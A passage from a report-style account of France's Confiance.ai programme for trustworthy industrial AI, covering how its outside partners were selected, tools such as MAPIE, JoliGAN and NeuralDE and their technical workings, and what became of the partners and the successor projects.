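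On balance, it was reasonable to give the industrial partners a large say, since the more likely failure was building tools that nobody used. But the committee would have been better with a few outsiders to ask whether a tool would be useful beyond the founding companies. The programme included outsiders for its humanities call the following year. Anyone copying the company call could easily do the same, and could also bar partners from judging direct competitors.

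### The second call and the firms that joined directly

In December 2021, the partners were considering a second call to companies because there were so many relevant startups, but they probably never held it. The next call, in April 2022, was for the humanities and social sciences. That July, ActuIA reported only the twelve firms from the 2021 call, and its October list of partners added no startups or small firms.

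The only evidence of a second call is from March 2024, when CEA-List reported fifteen startups among the programme's partners, three more than the first call had selected. One of the three was almost certainly Numalis, which makes Saimple, a tool for checking the robustness of neural networks. The other two are unexplained, but they more likely joined by direct agreement, since a second call would normally have brought in more than two firms and the partners had publicised the results of all their other calls.

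Numalis did not join the programme through the July 2021 call. Applications opened only on 1 July, and Numalis' *Launch of the Confiance.ai Program* describes Arnault Ioualalen presenting Saimple as part of the programme at the launch event that same day, in front of two ministers. The account also appears to count Numalis, wrongly, among the thirteen founders.

By October 2021 the partners were listing Numalis with three other organisations that had joined to contribute expertise and technology: Apsys, a risk and safety consultancy owned by Airbus; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; and ONERA, which had also won a place in the scientific call. The partners did not explain how they had chosen these four organisations or on what terms the four had joined.

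Numalis's direct entry helped the programme. Its tool, Saimple, dealt with robustness, which none of the twelve winners offered to guarantee, and the partners got it without waiting for a competition. Direct entry was less fair to other companies with similar tools, which were not publicly invited to apply until Numalis had already joined. Numalis's presence may even have discouraged them from applying, or led the committee to look for other skills.

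## What became of the outside contributions

The winning laboratories and firms worked inside the programme's seven projects, so most of their contributions went into shared tools and methods and are hard to trace individually. MAPIE and JoliGAN are the easiest to trace because the firms behind them published the software themselves.

### From a project to the public catalogue

In 2021, according to ActuIA, the partners wrote a detailed specification of what their engineers needed, tested existing software against it and produced about twenty reviews of the state of the art. At the end of the year they delivered a first "trust environment", a shared software workspace with automated steps for processing data and deploying models. The twelve firms joined in January 2022, so they had a common platform to connect their products to.

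A contribution then went through roughly four stages:

1. The laboratory or firm developed or adapted its method inside a project.
2. The project team tested it on a partner's use case, with real data and constraints.
3. The programme evaluated it as a component, meaning a piece of software or a method that others could reuse.
4. If it was good enough, it went into the public catalogue, and the end-to-end methodology could direct engineers to it.

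The methodology is a set of guidelines for specifying, building, testing and running a system that contains a learned model. The programme's second white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), dates most of this work to after 2021. The first, from 2022, offered only initial results, including a taxonomy of the attributes that make AI trustworthy.

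Engineers need a description of each component to know when to use it. IRT SystemX's *Welcome to neuralde's documentation!*, for example, has an "identity card" for NeuralDE, an image-cleaning library. The card lists robustness as the trust attribute, data engineers and algorithm engineers as the users, and robustness, operation and evaluation as the functional sets. The catalogue's nine functional sets also include explainability, uncertainty and data management.

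In October 2022 the programme had more than 100 components in design. By March 2024, CEA-List reported over 60 evaluated and accessible components, 30 of them developed in the programme. It also reported 15 startups and 17 academic partners. The number of components may have dropped because many failed their evaluation, or because the partners merged some or counted differently.

These totals do not show what the call winners supplied. The 30 or so components from elsewhere could be the firms' products, tools the founders already had, or open-source software. A winner could also have improved one of the programme's own 30 components without getting a separate entry.

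### MAPIE and the margin of error

MAPIE, Quantmetry's free Python library, uses conformal prediction, the technique behind the U2IS team's safety envelopes. It can add a margin of error to the output of almost any model without retraining the model.

Suppose a model forecasts that a customer will need 500 tonnes of liquid air tomorrow, and a planner needs to know how wrong that could be. The simplest method, split conformal prediction, measures the model's error on past days that were not used to train it. With 99 such days and a target of 90%, the planner takes the 90th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 12 tonnes, the forecast becomes 488 to 512 tonnes.

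In general, with $n$ calibration errors and an accepted risk $\alpha$, the margin is the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$.

The reason for $n+1$ is that tomorrow's error will join the other 99. If tomorrow is a day like the others, its error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin. Cordier, Blot and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Systematic Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction via the MAPIE library*, state the guarantee as

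$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\{Y_{n+1} \in \hat{C}(X_{n+1})\} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $\hat{C}(X_{n+1})$ is the interval for the new case and $Y_{n+1}$ the true value. In the example, the interval contains the true value between 90% and 91% of the time. The model does not have to be good for this to hold. A poor model simply gets a wide margin.

The data have to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. In practice, new cases have to come from the same conditions as the calibration cases. A new camera on a production line or a change of season can break this requirement.

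The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If one day in ten is very cold, a model could be within its margin on 95% of ordinary days and only 45% of very cold ones, and still reach 90% overall. This is a serious limit for critical systems. MAPIE has partial remedies, such as scaling the margin to the size of the prediction, or training the model to estimate where its errors will be larger.

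Taquet, Blot and colleagues (2022), in *MAPIE*, tested how prediction intervals respond to a sudden change. They forecast hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria and artificially cut demand by 2 gigawatts near the end of the test week. Intervals with fixed margins stopped covering the true values. Continually updating the margins from recent errors widened the intervals, but about a day late. That delay may be tolerable in planning gas deliveries, but it would make the method useless in a car.

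MAPIE is a success by most measures. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) calls it the most popular library of its kind, which is one of the few judgements by people outside the programme on a winner's work.

It is less clear how much Confiance.ai contributed to this success. Quantmetry began developing MAPIE in 2021, before it joined the programme. In their 2022 paper, Taquet and colleagues thanked Quantmetry and the Île-de-France region for funding, but did not thank Confiance.ai. The developers now list Confiance.ai as a financial supporter on the MAPIE website. The programme therefore helped pay for an existing library, which was the purpose of the call to companies.

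### JoliGAN and images of rare conditions

Jolibrain contributed JoliGAN, now called JoliGEN. It translates images from one domain to another, where a domain is a set of images with a common look, such as daytime street scenes. The programme probably used it mainly to produce training images of conditions that are hard to photograph.

One of its methods is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. To turn day into night, a generator alters daytime photographs, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the results from real night photographs. The generator improves until the discriminator can no longer separate them easily. The day and night photographs don't have to show the same streets, which is useful because matching photographs of the same traffic by day and by night are rare.

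The generator could still produce a convincing night scene with different cars in it. CycleGAN, one of the models in Jolibrain's software, deals with this by adding a second generator that translates the night image back into day. Training then penalises any difference from the original photograph. The software's documentation, *JoliGEN*, also describes checks that preserve labels, such as the boxes that mark cars, pedestrians and street signs.

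The method is useful for training data because it keeps the labels. A company with 10,000 labelled daytime images and a few hundred unlabelled night images could produce 10,000 labelled night images without paying anyone to annotate them. The same approach can make simulated images look real. Jolibrain also shows a generator that adds a little more snow each time it runs, which could help engineers find how much snow makes a detector start to fail.

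The generator can make the labels wrong. If it makes a pedestrian in dark clothes disappear into the background, the label still marks a person there, and the model learns from a false example. The generated nights will also resemble the few hundred real ones, so a model trained on them still needs to be tested on real night images from other places.

Jolibrain states that Confiance.ai supported parts of JoliGEN but does not specify which. This is better evidence than is available for most of the winners, but it does not show whether any industrial partner used the software.

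Air Liquide's bottle counting appears at first to show what became of the outside contributions. The company uses cameras to count gas bottles stored outdoors, but the counts were less accurate at night and in rain or snow because the model was trained mostly on images from sunny days. The programme's solution removed raindrops and snowflakes from the images and converted night images into day ones before the model processed them, so the model needed no retraining. CEA-List reported precision above 98%.

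However, IRT SystemX's *Boosting AI model performance in adverse conditions* (2025) credits the result to SystemX's own library, NeuralDE, which has a separate module for enhancing night images. Neither account mentions Jolibrain. NeuralDE cleans each image while the system is running, whereas JoliGAN's translations can prepare a model in advance. The case is therefore not evidence of what Jolibrain contributed.

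NeuralDE is still one of the programme's best results. According to SystemX, it halved the night-time counting error and Air Liquide put it into production. If accuracy and counting error measure the same thing, the error fell from a little under 4% to a little under 2%. The gain is modest in absolute terms but useful for a company that counts bottles every night.

### Where the trail stops

In July 2025 IRT SystemX published a brochure of its main results in AI. It covers four tools from Confiance.ai:

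| Tool | Purpose | Credited developers | Partners that tested or used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TADkit | Detecting anomalies in time series | SystemX, Air Liquide, CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry, Thales | Air Liquide, Naval Group |
| DebiAI | Exploring datasets and finding biases | SystemX | Thales, Safran |
| DQM | Measuring the quality and coverage of data | SystemX, Atos, CEA | Naval Group, Valeo |
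| NeuralDE | Removing rain, snow and darkness from images | SystemX | Air Liquide |

All the developers credited in the brochure are founding partners, which suggests that the founders built much of what the programme is now known for. It doesn't prove that the winners' tools failed, because SystemX had an obvious reason to show its own work.

Some results resemble what winners of the calls had offered. Thales used synthetic images, OKTAL-SE's speciality, to improve its training data for aerial photographs, but CEA-List does not name the supplier. The programme also validated its tools on autonomous driving, the field in which Golaem was to contribute, but again no supplier is named. CEA-List and SystemX do not mention Kereval's black-box tests in their accounts of the results.

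The laboratories' work is easier to find because researchers publish under their own names. The programme counted 120 published documents by March 2024. It is much harder to tell whether a thesis changed a tool. Faouzi Adjed co-supervised Le Coz's thesis on the conditions under which a classifier is reliable and also worked on DQM, a tool that measures how well data cover a system's operating conditions. Ideas could easily have passed from the thesis to the tool, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

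The public accounts include no results from the four SHS teams except the experiment on users' trust by Maille and colleagues. In October 2022 a Renault expert, Antoine Leblanc, praised the programme for helping to measure the social acceptability of AI at a workstation. But the SHS teams had started only the month before, so he was more likely referring to earlier work, perhaps by Simsoft-Industry.

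The Cour des comptes assessed the national strategy as a whole, so almost every figure on Confiance.ai's results comes from the people who ran it. Their claims of impact need some care, because "result" covers tools at very different stages of development. NeuralDE is in production at Air Liquide, while SystemX puts TADkit at TRL 3, which normally means an experimental proof of concept. That level is respectable for research software but far from ready for use in a critical system.

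### What happened to the winners

At least two of the twelve firms have since changed owners. According to ActuIA, Capgemini, a large French IT services company, announced on 28 October 2022 that it had agreed to buy Quantmetry. Quantmetry had joined the programme ten months earlier. Apple bought Datakalab in December 2023, according to the French magazine *Challenges*.

Development of MAPIE continued after Quantmetry's sale. PyData's conference speaker profile *Valentin Laurent* (2024) shows that the leader of the MAPIE team worked at Capgemini Invent, the group's consulting arm. The library has since reached version 1, and its developers' roadmap for 2026 includes tests that would help users check exchangeability, the condition on which the guarantee depends. The open-source licence protected the programme's investment, because the partners could have kept using the code even if Capgemini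 had lost interest.

Datakalab's sale is more awkward for a programme that wanted a sovereign French platform, because an American company now owns the firm's expertise in embedded AI. The purchase also suggests that the committee had picked a firm with valuable technology. Organisers of similar calls could ask for a lasting licence to the publicly funded work, which would keep the tools available and still let founders sell their companies.

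Some laboratories became more involved. ANITI, part of one winning entry in the scientific call, formed a separate partnership with Confiance.ai in September 2022 to test its research on certifiable and hybrid AI in industrial use cases.

### The successor association

The programme ended in September 2024. The partners had already announced a foundation to maintain its results. Six of the thirteen founders (Air Liquide, SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) led a year of preparation, and in September 2025 they set up the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit body, in Brussels.

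According to its *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), the European Trustworthy AI Association inherited more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools, which it offers under open-source licences. By the end of its preparatory year, it had made about 30 releases and had more than 30 member organisations, including research laboratories and startups from several countries. Because members share the cost of maintenance, the winners' contributions are more likely to survive than most research software, provided they are among the inherited tools.

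The association also runs contests on industrial problems. In the weld inspection challenge, participants made more than a thousand submissions and raised the combined trust score from 30 to 85. Such a contest is a cheaper way to get outside help than a call for expressions of interest, but the sponsor must be able to define the problem fully and publish the data.

The founders are also selling services based on the work. In April 2025 ActuIA listed regulatory compliance tools from Airbus Protect and industrialisation services from Sopra Steria, and reported plans for a startup to sell software for managing AI components. None of the twelve winning firms was among the service providers it listed. Thales (2026) has published its own end-to-end engineering lifecycle for trustworthy AI, in which it presents Confiance.ai as a pioneer of such methods.

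### StartAI and the CSIA project

IRT SystemX still works with small firms, but on different terms. Its *StartAI* describes a six-month support scheme in which a startup or small firm gets advice, training and access to the institute's software, including DebiAI, DQM and TADkit. SystemX first checks that the cooperation makes sense, then assesses the firm's product and draws up a plan to improve it.

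Unlike the 2021 call, which brought firms' technology into the programme, StartAI offers firms the technology the programme has developed. It is probably easier to run, since SystemX doesn't have to fit a dozen different products into a common platform. But it doesn't replace the call, because it gives firms no defined industrial use case and apparently no funding for their own development.

The research continues in a project called Trust in AI Systems (CSIA). IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) announced the 48-month project on 26 June 2026, with about ten planned use cases. These include a chatbot for querying historical flight data and a system that helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures. The new methods and tools are meant to extend those the association maintains.

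The industrial partners are Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and two companies from outside the original consortium, Octopize and Safenai. The academic partners are ONERA, Paris-Saclay University and SystemX. ONERA is the only winner of the scientific call among the partners. None of the twelve firms from the 2021 call is a partner, although the project is open to new members.

CSIA will work on generative AI and hybrid AI. According to the 2024 white paper, Confiance.ai had not addressed generative AI as a subject, which is understandable for a programme designed in 2020. But under the original roadmap, it was supposed to reach hybrid AI, at high criticality, by 2024. The return of hybrid AI as a main topic in 2026 suggests that the programme got less far than planned on the hardest part of its agenda.
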